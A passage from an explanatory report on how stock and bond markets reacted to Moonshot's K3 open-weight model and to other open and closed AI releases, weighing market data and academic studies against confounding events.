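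Investors seem to have been less worried about American closed developers, though the evidence is thin. Futures linked to the unlisted shares of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8% and 5.0%. These futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, and Taboga warns that they may have too few buyers and sellers for their prices to be reliable. A market analyst quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) put the two companies' combined loss at $314 billion. But the falls in the futures would amount to at most $66 billion if each company was worth no more than $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in May.

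The falls in cloud companies' share prices don't match the earlier analysis of who has most to lose. Microsoft makes more from reselling closed models than Amazon does, yet its shares fell less. Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar called the selling of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft shares "misplaced" because he didn't expect American businesses to adopt Chinese models to save money. Airbnb and DoorDash had done so, although cloud companies can also earn money by hosting those models.

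Analysts expected software companies to benefit. Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets told the same outlet that a capable, cheaper open model would reduce the cost of building applications. But The Next Web's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026) reports that investors had begun moving money from chip makers to business software two weeks before K3 appeared. A rise in software shares would therefore not have been clear evidence of K3's effect.

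Chip shares were also falling before Moonshot unveiled K3. The chip index lost about 10% over the whole week, according to InternetUA's summary. Taboga's window covers a fall of 5.8%, so the index had already lost about 4.5% that week before the unveiling. *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (Choe, 2026) describes weeks of worry that chip shares had become too expensive, as well as rising oil prices because of the war with Iran. On July 28, the index fell by as much as 6% as panic spread from South Korea's stock market, according to *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’* (Roytburg, 2026). With swings this large, it is impossible to tell how much of Nvidia's 4.6% fall K3 caused.

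### Looking at many releases instead of two

Studying many releases reduces the influence of any one bad week. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examined 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open-weight. Yields on long-term US government bonds rose by about 0.1 percentage points around a typical open release and fell by about as much around a typical closed one. Investors may therefore expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently, but the study can't establish why. American technology companies closely tied to AI may have done worse around open releases, but the evidence is too uncertain for a firm conclusion.

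Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used OpenRouter's records instead of relying mainly on release dates. They measured how closely each company's share price moved with weekly growth in AI use, then sorted the companies into five groups by this measure. From January 2024 to April 2026, shares in the group that moved most closely with AI use returned 0.60 percentage points a week more than shares in the group that moved least closely with it. The difference was 0.52 points when they counted only the use of closed models, and 0.23 points when they counted only the use of open-weight models.

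Investors therefore seem to have earned more from companies that did better when closed-model use rose. But the data end before open-weight models handled most of the tokens sent through routers in the summer of 2026. The companies whose shares moved most closely with AI use also included many retailers, so the result is better evidence of which businesses investors expect AI to help than of whether Nvidia, Amazon or Google profits from free models.
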